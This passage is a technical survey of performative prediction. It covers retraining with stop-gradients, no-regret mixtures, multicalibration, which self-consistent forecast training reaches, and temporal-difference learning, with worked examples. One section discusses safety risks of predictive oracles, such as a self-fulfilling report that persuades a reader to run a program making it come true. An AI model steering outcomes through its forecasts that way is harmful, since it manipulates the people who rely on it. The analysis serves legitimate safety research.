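The general theorem for gradient descent does not reflect this advantage. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues require the sensitivity ε to be below γ/((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)). For the quadratic rule and η = 0.1, this limit is about 0.38, which is stricter than the limit of 1 for full retraining. The traffic service has a sensitivity of 2 and fails both conditions. Gradient descent still succeeds here because of the direction of the public's response, and sensitivity measures only the size of that response.

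### Training on the whole record

Many developers would avoid the traffic cycle without planning to, by keeping their old data. If the service fits each new forecast to everything it has recorded, the forecast is the average of all past outcomes. Round t moves that average 1/t of the way to f(p), so training on the whole record is gradient descent with shrinking steps. Starting again from 0.4, the forecasts are 0.690, 0.435, 0.499 and 0.500.

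Retraining on only the most recent rounds of data also helps. For a single event, averaging the last two rounds makes retraining settle near a self-consistent forecast if f′ is between −2 and 1, and averaging the last three extends the lower limit to −3. The traffic service's slope is exactly −2, the lower limit for two rounds. Its forecasts still approach 0.5 with two rounds because the curve is less steep further from that point, but the swings die out slowly.

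Khorsandi and colleagues prove results of this kind for general models. In a framework related to that of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, they show that averaging the last two datasets lets retraining converge when the constant that must normally stay below 1 is as high as 1.155. They also show that in the original framework, for any scheme that mixes past datasets in fixed proportions, there is some problem where each round multiplies the error by at least about εβ/2γ, so reusing data can at best halve the guaranteed factor.

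They tested the idea on a simulated lender whose applicants change their data in response to its model, and measured how much deploying a model changed that model's own loss. Training on the last two datasets instead of only the latest nearly halved this change in the early rounds. Including more datasets gave smaller further gains and required more memory and computing time.

### Stable mixtures when no forecast is stable

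Retraining can't settle on a self-consistent forecast if none exists, however much old data it uses. Under the officials' rule, a Covid-19 wave is certain if its forecast probability is 0.5 or lower, and is prevented if the forecast is higher. Retraining on only the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1. Training on the whole record, starting from a forecast of 0, gives 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.571 and so on. These forecasts approach 0.5 and a wave comes about half the time, but each forecast misses the outcome that follows it by at least 0.5.

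*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that such a sequence is stable in a broader sense for every possible response. The proof relies on *regret*, which is a learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model on the same outcomes. A *no-regret* algorithm keeps regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds T, so regret per round tends to zero. This guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast.

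The theorem is about a mixture of all the models that a no-regret algorithm produces over T rounds, with one model drawn at random for each deployment. On the outcomes that this mixture brings about, no single model would have an expected loss lower than the mixture's by more than the regret per round. The proof needs no assumption about f, because the no-regret guarantee holds even when an adversary chooses the outcomes, and so it also holds when the public reacts to forecasts. The remaining step is to replace the recorded outcomes with their probabilities, which works because the differences between the two average out to zero.

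Regret in this sense holds the outcomes fixed, as a stop-gradient does, because it compares the learner's forecast with an alternative on the outcomes that the learner's forecast produced. One can also define regret by scoring the alternative on the outcomes it would have produced itself. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, Jagadeesan and colleagues studied that version in 2022, and there no-regret learning leads to performatively optimal forecasts. A developer who wants an indifferent predictor therefore needs to check which comparison "no-regret" refers to.

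Retraining on the whole record is a classical no-regret algorithm called *follow-the-leader*, which always deploys the model that has done best so far. For the quadratic rule, Farina and Perdomo's bound on its expected regret per round after T rounds is (ln T + 1)/T, which is 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000. Gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps has the same bound. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, gradient descent still has a bound that shrinks like 1/√T.

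The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover retraining on the latest data alone. In the traffic cycle, the service's loss is 0.94 per round, while a constant forecast of 0.5 would have had a loss of 0.25, so its regret grows by 0.69 every round. The guarantee also applies only to a model drawn at random from all past models, including the early ones, not to the most recent model by itself.

### How accurate a stable mixture is

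A stable mixture can be much less accurate than a self-consistent forecast. Under the quadratic rule, the expected loss of a forecast p is (p − f(p))² plus the event's own uncertainty, f(p)(1 − f(p)). The best constant alternative r is the average of f(p) over the mixture. Its expected loss is the variance of f(p) plus the same uncertainty. The mixture is therefore stable exactly when

average of (p − f(p))² ≤ variance of f(p)

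Under the officials' rule, f(p) is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so its variance is 0.25. Forecasts near 0.5 have a mean squared error of about 0.25, so they just pass. When the forecasts in a mixture instead gather around one value where f is continuous, as in the traffic example, the variance of f(p) goes to zero and the forecasts must become accurate.

Oesterheld and colleagues state a stronger result for their no-regret setting, that regret is sublinear (grows more slowly than the number of rounds) if and only if prediction error is. The equivalence is easy to derive when regret compares each forecast with the best one for that round, instead of with one constant alternative. That best forecast is f(p), and under the quadratic rule reporting p instead adds (p − f(p))² to the expected loss, so total regret is the sum of the squared errors. Because errors lie between 0 and 1, the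 average squared error tends to zero exactly when the average error does.

No learner can always achieve low regret against this more demanding comparison. Under the officials' rule, every forecast is off by at least 0.5, so regret grows by at least 0.25 per round.

### Forecasts that pass many tests

Perdomo sets a stricter standard for a random mixture, without assuming that f is continuous, by requiring the forecasts to pass a collection of tests. Each test weights every case according to the forecast and what the forecaster knew, and the forecaster passes if her weighted errors average out to nearly zero. One test might give most weight to forecasts near 0.7, another to forecasts about small banks. A forecaster who passes every test is *multicalibrated*.

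In 2005, Vovk and colleagues published an algorithm that achieves this. For each candidate forecast p, the program adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to cases that resemble the current one. If the sum is positive even at p = 1, the program forecasts 1, and if it is negative even at p = 0, it forecasts 0. Otherwise it forecasts a p at which the sum is zero. In each case, the new error can't reinforce the accumulated ones, whatever the outcome, so the rule works even when the forecast itself causes the outcome.

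Perdomo proves that choosing at random among the program's past predictors gives a multicalibrated forecaster. With 100 tests and a million recorded cases, every weighted average error is below about 0.021 with 95% probability, and with 10,000 cases this bound is ten times as large. He also shows that multicalibrated forecasts are performatively stable, provided the tests include suitable comparisons with the alternative models.

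The tests in this bound must vary continuously with the forecast, so each gives almost equal weights to 0.5 and a higher forecast if the two are close enough. Under the officials' rule, a forecaster can therefore pass them just by tossing a coin between two such forecasts.

Perdomo's main reservation is that multicalibrated forecasts can have very high loss. In his example, f(p) is p + 0.01 for forecasts up to 0.5 and p − 0.01 above that. A forecaster who mixes 0.5 with a value just above it is multicalibrated but has a loss of about 0.25, the highest possible in this example, while always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1 would give a loss of 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer outcomes as well as describe them. That makes sense if the aim is to make the world predictable, but a developer who chose a stop-gradient to avoid steering has already accepted such losses.

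### The cost of finding one stable model, and several learners

When a single continuous function f governs a yes-or-no event, a self-consistent forecast is easy to find even if retraining cycles. The forecaster publishes 0.5 and measures f(0.5). If the result is above 0.5, a self-consistent forecast lies above 0.5, and if it is below, one lies below. She then repeats the test at the midpoint of the remaining interval. If she can measure f exactly, halving the interval 20 times locates a self-consistent forecast to within a millionth.

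The halving method fails when many parameters influence the outcomes together. Farina and Perdomo report a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a fixed margin, even for smooth, strongly convex losses. PPAD problems, such as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game, always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for solving them. Random mixtures of models avoid this obstacle because a mixture can be stable even if none of its models is.

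Several predictors can also influence the same events, as when rival navigation apps send drivers down the same roads. Narang and colleagues showed in 2023 that retraining converges for all of them if the squares of their ratios εβ/γ add up to less than 1. This condition gets harder to meet as more predictors join. If each app has a ratio of 0.4, the condition holds for at most six apps.

Farina and Perdomo replace this condition with the requirement that every learner use a no-regret algorithm on its own data. The mixture then consists of past rounds, each with the models that all the apps deployed in it. On average over these rounds, no app could have gained much by switching to one fixed model. This holds for the past rounds without any coordination between the apps. To deploy the mixture in the future, though, the apps would all have to draw the same past round, because each app's models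 from a round fit the models the others deployed in that round.

The same argument applies when people also react to past forecasts. If depositors react to last month's forecasts as well as today's, the outcomes depend on the whole history, and f no longer describes them. Farina and Perdomo prove that, over the whole sequence, a no-regret learner still does almost as well as any fixed model would have done on the same outcomes.

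### Which results cover neural networks

The convergence theorem of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues doesn't cover neural networks, since it requires a loss that is strongly convex in the parameters. Such a loss has exactly one minimum. In a neural network, swapping two hidden units along with their connections gives different parameters but the same forecasts, so a best setting is usually one of many.

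The logarithmic loss can fail the same condition even without a network, because programs usually adjust the log-odds of a forecast instead of the probability, and the loss flattens as the log-odds become large. Full retraining on a single event still replaces the forecast p with f(p), so retraining can work even when the condition fails.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel developed a framework for neural networks in 2023, and Khorsandi and colleagues improved its convergence rate. The framework requires the loss to be strongly convex in the predictions, and the quadratic rule meets this condition whatever model produces them. It also uses a different measure of sensitivity, which is stricter in simple cases. For the coin, the improved theorem guarantees only that the error halves each round, although it falls to a fifth of its previous value.

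The framework also requires that every round find the best possible fit and that the available predictors form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two is also available. Real networks don't fully meet either requirement. Averaging the outputs of two networks, for example, generally gives a function that no single network of the same size can compute exactly. The theorem is therefore a better guide to very large, thoroughly trained networks than to small ones.

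Farina and Perdomo's theorem applies to any learner with low regret, but the algorithms they use to guarantee low regret need a loss that is convex in the parameters. One of their bounds, for the squared and logarithmic losses of linear models, also grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so it would be uninformative for a model with billions of them. In Perdomo's theorem, a finite collection of neural networks can compute the tests that the forecaster passes, but a different kind of program makes the forecasts.

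None of these theorems guarantees that ordinary gradient descent on a large network's weights will converge, but a local calculation gives conditions under which it does. Suppose that a network is already close to self-consistent forecasts on a set of questions, that it can adjust each forecast separately, and that each event responds only to its own forecast. Because the questions share weights, updating one forecast also moves the others. If f′ is below 1 for every question, small enough steps under the quadratic rule still reduce the sum of the squared errors, each weighted by 1 − f′. The forecasts therefore converge, though the shared weights affect their path and speed.

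## Which self-consistent forecast training reaches

Retraining can't settle on the bank's middle self-consistent forecast, 0.6, because the response function is too steep there. The function is less steep at the other two, with a slope of 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so retraining pulls nearby forecasts towards them.

A first forecast of 0.59 therefore falls, slowly at first, to 0.588 and then 0.585. After 22 rounds of full retraining, it is within one percentage point of 0.1. A first forecast of 0.61 climbs to 0.9 instead. The starting points that lead to a given fixed point make up its *basin of attraction*. The basin of 0.1 is every forecast below 0.6, and the basin of 0.9 is every forecast above it. If two newspapers' first forecasts differ by two percentage points, the chance of a run can end up at 10% for one newspaper and 90% for the other.

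Nothing in this procedure compares the two results. Each update uses only the gap between the current forecast and the actual probability that it produces. The two honest forecasts happen to have the same expected loss, 0.09, but training would ignore a difference too. Suppose the highest fixed point were 0.95 instead of 0.9:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.95)

The self-consistent forecast of 0.95 has an expected loss of 0.0475, about half the loss at 0.1. Training that starts at 0.59 still goes to 0.1, and training that starts at 0.61 goes to 0.95, because the update has no term for the difference in loss between the two forecasts or for the depositors' savings.

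### Step size, noise and the order of outcomes

Under the quadratic rule, the size of an exact gradient step hardly matters for the bank, because only an enormous step could carry the forecast across 0.6, but under the logarithmic rule it can matter a lot. Suppose a program adjusts the probability directly and starts at 0.01, where the actual probability of a run is 0.081. The loss is very steep there, so a step size of 0.05 moves the forecast to 0.37, and further training lowers it to 0.1. A step size of 0.1 moves the forecast to 0.73, and further training raises it to 0.9.

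Real training also uses outcomes instead of probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a version that updates the forecast after each outcome. With the quadratic rule and a step size of 0.1, the new forecast is 0.8p if no run follows and 0.8p + 0.2 if one does. Starting from 0.6, two runs followed by two outcomes without a run bring the forecast to 0.476, in the basin of 0.1. The same outcomes in the opposite order bring it to 0.606, in the basin of 0.9.

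With a constant step size, the forecast never settles permanently. From 0.1, four runs in a row would carry it past the dividing line at 0.6, and the probability of that is about 0.5%. From 0.9, two outcomes in a row without a run would carry it back across, with a probability of 2.6%. The forecast leaves 0.9 more easily because 0.9 is closer to the dividing line, although the two fixed points have equal loss.

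Noise can make training slightly more likely to end at a forecast whose outcome is more predictable. The variance of a single-outcome update at a fixed point is proportional to p(1 − p), so a forecast near 0.5 fluctuates more than one near 0 or 1. If two basins are otherwise alike, training with constant steps will spend more time in the one where the outcome is more predictable, even though no update rewards predictability.

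Shrinking the steps lets training settle, and early outcomes then have the most influence on where it settles. A newspaper that forecasts the average of its whole record would forecast 0.6 after six runs in ten cases. The next outcome would move the forecast to either 0.636 or 0.545, which are on opposite sides of the dividing line. After 600 runs in 1,000 cases, the next outcome would move it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

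### Training on average historical loss

A *backwards-facing oracle*, a design Armstrong discussed in 2018, adjusts its current forecast to lower the average loss that forecast would have had on all past outcomes. Treutlein and Hudson analyze a version that takes one gradient step at a time on this average. They prove that, for a smooth proper score and a continuous response function, this version can converge only to a fixed point.

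The proof starts by assuming that the forecasts converge to some value. Outcomes then eventually occur with a probability close to f at that value, and these later outcomes come to outweigh the earlier ones in the average. The gradient of the average loss therefore approaches the ordinary stop-gradient update. If that update weren't zero, the forecasts would keep moving and so wouldn't converge.

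A long record of past forecasts can matter more than a new system's first forecast. Suppose the newspaper has published 0.3 a thousand times, and runs followed 246 times. It then installs a new system that starts at 0.9 and trains on this record with a step size of 0.1. Each step moves the forecast a fifth of the way towards 0.246, so it drops below 0.6 after three steps, and the few new outcomes barely change the average. The system most likely ends up at 0.1 because of its predecessor's forecasts.

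Convergence is very slow near the end. Near 0.1, the record has to become about 46 times as long before the expected distance to the fixed point falls to a tenth of its current value. Near 0.9, where the slope is steeper, it has to become about 600 times as long. An average over all of history can therefore look settled while it is still far from a self-consistent forecast.

A predictor with more inputs can also reach different fixed points for different input values. Suppose the system knows the day of the week, and by chance the early record contains many runs on Mondays. Training may then settle on a forecast of 0.9 for Mondays and 0.1 for other days. New data will confirm both forecasts, and an analyst who studies the record will correctly find that this bank is more likely to have a run on a Monday, but only because the newspaper keeps forecasting runs on Mondays.

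### What an honest score maximizer would choose

Training on the full gradient usually leads to dishonest forecasts, so comparing it with stop-gradient training confuses differences in honesty with differences in the choice of outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues separate the two by asking which fixed point a predictor would pick if it wanted the best expected score but could publish only honest forecasts.

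They prove that the maximizer never picks a fixed point that lies between two others or, with more than two outcomes, one that is a weighted average of others. This is because the expected score of an honest forecast, G, is a strictly convex function of the probability. At a point between two others, a strictly convex curve lies below the straight line joining them, so at least one of the two must score higher. In the bank example, this rules out the fixed point at 0.6. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected loss of an honest forecast is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its uncertainty, so the maximizer chooses the fixed point with the lowest entropy.

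For the original bank, this predictor would be indifferent between 0.1 and 0.9 under either rule. If the upper fixed point were 0.95 instead, it would always publish 0.95, wherever it started.

Stop-gradient training also avoids the bank's middle fixed point, but because of the response curve's slope there rather than the loss. When a smooth response curve crosses the diagonal several times, its fixed points alternate between attracting and repelling, at least for small training steps. If a curve crosses at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, training can settle on 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. A system that starts at 0.45 will end at 0.5, where the outcome is least predictable, and the honest score maximizer would never choose that forecast.

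### A stable signal under strong feedback

Often part of an outcome doesn't depend on the forecast at all. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what retraining does with that part. In his example, a video site predicts how long a visitor will watch each video, and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Let s be a video's quality, which is the *stable signal*, and h its predicted watch time. The average actual watch time is

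a·s + b·h

where a is the strength of the signal and b the strength of the site's influence. The site repeatedly fits a new predictor to the latest data by squared loss, and may add a penalty c·h² that discourages large predictions. This kind of penalty is called *regularization*. Each round replaces h with

(a·s + b·h)/(1 + c)

Without a penalty, retraining converges to a prediction of a/(1 − b) times the quality if b is between −1 and 1. If b is 0.9, this prediction is ten times quality's direct contribution to watch time. If b is −0.5, meaning that higher predictions reduce watch time, it is two thirds of that contribution.

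The response here is a straight line, which crosses the diagonal only once unless b is 1, so only one prediction is self-consistent and the starting point no longer matters. Hardt extends the result to probabilities by assuming that the event's log-odds respond linearly, which again allows only one self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1. The bank's curve has three self-consistent forecasts, so it doesn't fit this model. The theory therefore explains how a weak signal can survive strong feedback, but not why training would reach the forecast of a quiet bank rather than a panic.

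Regularization makes retraining converge even when the influence is strong. With b = 3 and no penalty, predictions grow without limit. With c = 6, they converge to a/4 times the quality, and each round reduces their distance from that limit to three sevenths of its previous value. But these predictions are far from self-consistent. At the regularized fixed point, the actual value is always 1 + c times the prediction, so people watch each video seven times as long as the site predicts. Oesterheld and colleagues object to regularized scoring rules for a similar reason. Such rules are no longer proper, so they reward misreporting even about events that the forecast can't affect.

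When b is the same for every video, a developer can correct the scale afterwards. Each change in the predictions is b/(1 + c) times the previous change, so the developer can calculate b from three successive predictors and then use it to find the self-consistent prediction. With b = 3, though, that prediction is −a/2 times the quality, which is a negative watch time for every good video. Real watch times can't be negative, so the straight line can only describe real viewers over a limited range.

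Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of the videos but not the absolute numbers. If only the ranking matters, the site can also rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. He proves that this recovers the ranking by quality for any positive b, unless the first predictor is exactly the reverse of the signal.

The ranking is less reliable when influence differs between videos. Suppose a = 1, and one video has a quality of 1 and an influence of 0.2, while another has a quality of 0.8 and an influence of 0.6. Their self-consistent predictions are 1.25 and 2, so the lower-quality video ranks first, and people do watch it longer, because retraining has amplified the video whose audience responds more to promotion. With a penalty of c = 2, the predictions are 0.357 and 0.333, and the higher-quality video ranks first again. A large enough penalty makes the differences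 in influence unimportant, but it also makes the predictions much too low.

Hardt's calculations also show how long the starting model can influence later ones. He considers a language model that developers repeatedly retrain on a mixture of real text and text from earlier models. If each round uses 10% real text and 90% output from the latest model, the model's difference from real text shrinks by a tenth per round, so after 22 rounds it is less than a tenth of its original size. If the developers instead keep all past data and add the same mixture each round, reducing the difference by another factor of ten eventually requires 10 billion times as many rounds as they have already run. Without any real text, the model never changes. These results assume unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round.

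### Stable forecasts with high loss

When outcomes respond weakly to forecasts, stable and optimal models are close together, so it hardly matters which one training reaches. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between them that applies to every stable model, so the bound can't be small when several stable models lie far apart. The bank's forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.8 apart, so any valid bound on their distance from the same optimal forecast must be at least 0.4.

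High loss is possible even with a single stable forecast that retraining always finds. Suppose f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The slope is 0.8, so retraining converges to 0.5 from any start. There the expected quadratic loss is 0.25. A forecast of 0 makes the event happen 10% of the time and has a loss of 0.1, and a forecast of 1 makes it happen 90% of the time and also has a loss of 0.1. In fact, the expected loss is

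L(p) = 0.25 − 0.6(p − 0.5)²

so the stable forecast has the highest loss of all.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* proves that this can happen in general models when the sensitivity ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, which under the quadratic rule means a slope between 0.5 and 1. The standard theorem still guarantees that retraining converges throughout this range. The loss of a probability forecast can't exceed 1, but for models whose parameters can vary widely, the gap in loss between the stable and the optimal model can be arbitrarily large.

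Which results are bad depends on the forecast's purpose. The forecast of 0.5 is exactly right, and its loss is high only because the event is as uncertain as a coin toss. If the event were a bank run, depositors would prefer the forecast of 0, which understates the risk by ten percentage points but keeps it at 10%. They would not want the forecast of 1, which has the same low loss but makes a run likely.

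Researchers who care mainly about loss have tried to find optimal models directly. Many of their convergence proofs need the loss to be convex once the model's influence is included, an assumption that *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) calls hard to verify. In the example above, the loss isn't convex, and full-gradient descent goes to 0 from any start below 0.5 and to 1 from any start above. So initialization can decide the outcome with the full gradient too, because descent with either gradient compares a forecast only with its close neighbours.

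*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can certify that a model is stable from the data it produces, but can certify that it is optimal only by knowing the loss every alternative would have after deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data there never give a reason to change the model. A newspaper that publishes a forecast of 0.1 would have to publish 0.9 and see what happened to the bank to measure how much better or worse 0.9 is.

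### When users and predictor drift together

So far, f has stayed fixed while the forecast changed. But people may also change how they respond to a predictor as they get used to it, and the people and the predictor can then drift to a very predictable outcome that neither was aiming for.

A hypothetical app forecasts whether a man will go running each morning. Left to himself, he runs on 60% of mornings, and the app learns to forecast 0.6. He then starts to treat any forecast above 0.5 as a suggestion to run. If he follows the suggestion half the time and otherwise behaves as before, he runs on 80% of mornings, and the forecast rises to 0.8. The app now seems more accurate, so he relies on it more. Once he follows the suggestion 90% of the time, he runs on 96% of mornings. The app's expected loss has fallen from 0.24 to 0.038, although every update used a stop-gradient and so gave the app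 no credit for changing his behavior.

The selection happens through his trust. Forecasts that he finds easy to follow come true more often, which makes him more willing to follow later ones. If the app forecast his whole day, the patterns that worked best as instructions would gradually replace the rest. This is a possible mechanism, not an experimental finding, and its strength would depend on how much people defer to forecasts about themselves. Removing the influence term from the gradient therefore doesn't remove every pressure towards predictable outcomes, because some of it can come from the users.

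The end point could be harmless, or even good for the man's health. But the same process would work equally well if he had started out running on 40% of mornings and taken each forecast below 0.5 as advice to stay in bed.

### Whether an unchosen outcome is safer

Oesterheld and colleagues argue that stop-gradients are safer partly because accidents such as initialization, rather than a goal, determine the fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson give the standard AI safety reason why this matters, which is that it is dangerous to let a powerful system optimize the world for a goal that people don't share.

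Exact retraining can also end in disaster, even if only by accident. If the newspaper picked its first forecast uniformly at random, retraining would end at 0.9 in 40% of cases. The honest score maximizer would do worse than that if the upper fixed point were 0.95, since it would always choose that point, where there is a panic. But if the lower fixed point were 0.05 and the upper one 0.9, it would always choose the lower one, where the bank stays quiet. Because the most predictable outcome isn't always the least harmful, either method can come out ahead in a small example like this one.

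First forecasts aren't usually random, though. A system trained on ordinary banking history will start with a low forecast, because runs are rare, and further training will take it to 0.1. Training of this kind tends to preserve the conditions that produced its data. That is reassuring for a sound bank, but much less so in policing or credit scoring, where the existing pattern may be the problem. Errors can also be correlated, because a single network trained on a few years of panic might start above 0.6 for every bank in the country.

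The case that training does not optimize the choice among self-consistent forecasts is stronger when the predictor writes text. A few of the enormous number of possible reports might be self-fulfilling in bizarre ways, such as by persuading the reader to run a program that makes the report come true. A system that searched all reports for the lowest loss might select one of these. Gradual training would probably never find such a report if it works only when every detail is right, because its basin of attraction would be tiny.

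This protection is weaker when a milder form of the manipulation already works a little. People comply slightly more with a slightly more persuasive report, which makes the report slightly more accurate, so training can approach the extreme version in small steps. The man with the running app followed such a path.

Treutlein and Hudson therefore claim only that a stop-gradient could make an oracle safer if there is a single fixed point and it is safe, or if a randomly chosen fixed point is likely to be safe. A developer would have to know a good deal about the response function to tell whether either condition holds. With that knowledge, the developer could also choose the initialization deliberately, for instance by starting the newspaper's system at 0.05, but would then be choosing the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson think the safest oracles would forecast only things that their forecasts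 can't influence.

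## Temporal-difference learning and other methods that hold their target fixed

Reinforcement learning researchers have held a moving target fixed during training since at least 1988, when Richard Sutton published temporal-difference (TD) learning. A TD learner predicts future reward, and its targets move because they contain its own predictions, not because people read those predictions. TD learning has been studied and used for decades, so it offers a test of what a stop-gradient does and when it fails.

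### Predicting value from value

The *value* of a state is the total reward that a learner can expect after reaching it, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds about 0.35. A learner could wait for all the rewards before correcting its estimate, but TD learning corrects it after a single step. Suppose the learner moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r. Its new estimate of what s was worth is

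r + γV(s′)

where V(s′) is its current estimate for the next state. The *TD error* δ is this target minus the old estimate V(s). The simplest version of the method, TD(0), moves V(s) a fraction α of the way to the target:

V(s) → V(s) + αδ

When the estimates come from a formula with parameters, such as a neural network, TD(0) changes the parameters in the direction that raises V(s), in proportion to δ. The same parameters also produce V(s′), so the target moves too. Ollivier (2018) explains in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* that the step brings V(s) closer to the target's current value and ignores the resulting change in V(s′). This is called a *semi-gradient* step, and programmers implement it by putting a stop-gradient on the target.

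In 1995, Leemon Baird proposed the alternative, a *residual-gradient* method that also differentiates the target, so a positive TD error both raises V(s) and lowers V(s′). Lowering V(s′) reduces the error by moving the target, as the influence term does for a forecast.

### What goes wrong when the target moves to meet the estimate

A textbook example called the A-split has three states and no discounting. Every episode starts in A and moves to B or C with equal probability and no reward. The episode then ends with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. The true values are therefore A = 1/2, B = 1 and C = 0.

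Suppose the learner has these values and moves from A to B. The TD error is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. With α = 0.1, TD(0) raises A to 0.55 and leaves B unchanged. Moves to C will lower A about as often, so A keeps varying around 1/2 while B and C stay correct. The residual-gradient step also raises A to 0.55, but it lowers B to 0.95. When the episode then ends with a reward of 1, B rises only to 0.955.

Over many episodes, the residual steps with this single-sample gradient lead to B = 3/4 and C = 1/4. These values minimize the squared TD error:

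| | A | B | C | Squared error leaving A | Squared error leaving B or C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD(0) | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Residual gradient | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The true values have twice the loss of the false ones. Either B or C can follow A, unpredictably, so a correct estimate for A always misses the next value by 1/2. The method reduces this error by moving the estimates for B and C closer together, which adds some error in predicting the final reward.

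The squared TD error on the first step splits into two parts:

((B + C)/2 − A)² + ((B − C)/2)²

The first part is the squared average error, and the second is the variance of the target. The true values make the first part zero, but only false values of B and C can reduce the second. Similarly, a newspaper that raises its forecast from 0.9 to 1 accepts some inaccuracy to make the event less uncertain.

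So the harm comes from differentiating the variance, and a developer could in principle differentiate only the average error. Baird's full method does this by drawing two independent next states from the same starting state, which an ordinary stream of experience doesn't provide. With two draws, it finds the true values in the A-split. But it can still fail if the learner can't tell some states apart. Suppose A is really two states that look identical, one always leading to B and the other always to C. No transition is random any more, so the second draw always matches the first, and the method gives 3/4 and 1/4 again, while TD(0) still finds 1 and 0.

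A developer who wants honest forecasts could use the same idea instead of a stop-gradient. If the newspaper could observe two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ after publishing the same forecast, the average of (p − y₁)(p − y₂) would be (p − f(p))², which is zero exactly at the self-consistent forecasts. Full-gradient descent on this quantity wouldn't favor predictable events, but it would still credit a forecast for moving the event's probability toward itself, and it would need an estimate of how depositors respond. In the bank example, it would settle on 0.6 from any start between 0.3 and about 0.77, whereas stop-gradient training never settles there.

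### A step that descends no fixed loss

It is natural to ask what TD(0) minimizes instead of the squared TD error. In general there is no answer, and the A-split shows why. Averaged over episodes, the TD(0) steps are proportional to

- (B + C)/2 − A for the estimate A
- (1 − B)/2 for the estimate B
- −C/2 for the estimate C

If these steps were the downhill slopes of some smooth loss, the effect of B on the step for A would have to equal the effect of A on the step for B, because mixed second derivatives don't depend on the order of differentiation. Here the first effect is 1/2 and the second is zero, so no such loss exists.

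Ollivier found an exception for *reversible* processes, which in the long run move from s to s′ as often as from s′ to s. A random walk through a network of two-way streets is an example. A TD step accounts for how the next state's value affects the current estimate but omits the reverse effect. In a reversible process, the omitted effects match the included ones, so the average step is exactly a gradient. The loss combines the squared errors of the values with the squared errors of the differences between neighboring values. The theorem also covers neural networks, but Ollivier notes that reversibility is restrictive and mainly suits navigation problems. For linear models without reversibility, *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) shows that the average TD step is a *splitting* of the gradient of a quadratic function. Such a step makes the same progress toward the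 solution as a gradient step, up to a constant factor, but it can also move sideways.

The corresponding condition for forecasts is symmetric influence. If a newspaper publishes forecasts for two banks, the stop-gradient update under the quadratic rule descends a fixed loss only if each bank's forecast affects the other bank by the same amount. No such loss exists if a large bank's forecast frightens a small bank's depositors but the small bank's forecast doesn't frighten the large bank's.

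With a single forecast, asymmetry can't arise, so the accuracy term 2(p − f(p)) is always the slope of some function. But that function doesn't measure forecast quality. For the original bank, it is about 0.026 lower at a forecast of 0.1 than at 0.9, even though the two forecasts have the same expected loss.

### Where TD learning settles and where it diverges

If a table stores a separate estimate for each state, TD(0) converges to the true values under standard conditions on the step sizes. For estimates that are linear in the parameters, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD(0) converges with probability one when the learner trains *on-policy*, meaning that it updates each state as often as the behavior it is evaluating visits that state. At the limit, the estimates equal the best linear fit to their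 own targets, so the limit is stable in the same sense as a performatively stable model. It usually isn't the best linear fit to the true values, and its error can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times that of the best fit, or ten times if γ is 0.9.

Without on-policy data, TD can diverge. Suppose one parameter w determines two estimates, w for the first state and 2w for the second. The first state always leads to the second with no reward, and the learner trains on that transition alone. The target is then 2γw, and each step multiplies w by

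1 + α(2γ − 1)

If γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, w grows by 8% per step, from 10 to about 22,000 after 100 steps. With no rewards, the correct value of w is zero. Each increase in the first estimate raises the second by twice as much, so the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it. On-policy training would also include transitions out of the second state, which would correct the inflated estimate.

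The condition for a single forecast explains this failure. Small steps converge only if the map from w to its target has a slope below 1. That slope is 2γ, so γ must be below 1/2. The bank's middle forecast is unstable for the same reason.

Most work on this problem changes the algorithm. Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie (2025), in *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains*, instead ask how different the data may be before the ordinary algorithm becomes unsafe. For every pair of neighboring states, they compare the probability of moving one way with the probability of moving back. If these ratios differ by at most a factor c between the process under evaluation and the one that supplies the states, TD(0) converges whenever

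γ < 2/(c + 1)

Suppose a walker on a line steps right 60% of the time and left otherwise, so the ratio is 1.5. A learner estimates this walker's values at states visited by a second walker, who steps either way equally often and so has a ratio of 1. Then c is 1.5, and the theorem guarantees convergence for any γ below 0.8. If the two processes match, c is 1 and convergence is guaranteed for every γ below 1, as in the on-policy theorem. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so TD may also converge for γ well above this limit.

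A penalty on large parameters can also restore convergence. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, a penalty that subtracts more than 0.8w from the update direction makes w shrink. As with Hardt's video site, training then generally settles at a different point from the original fixed point.

### Target networks as repeated retraining

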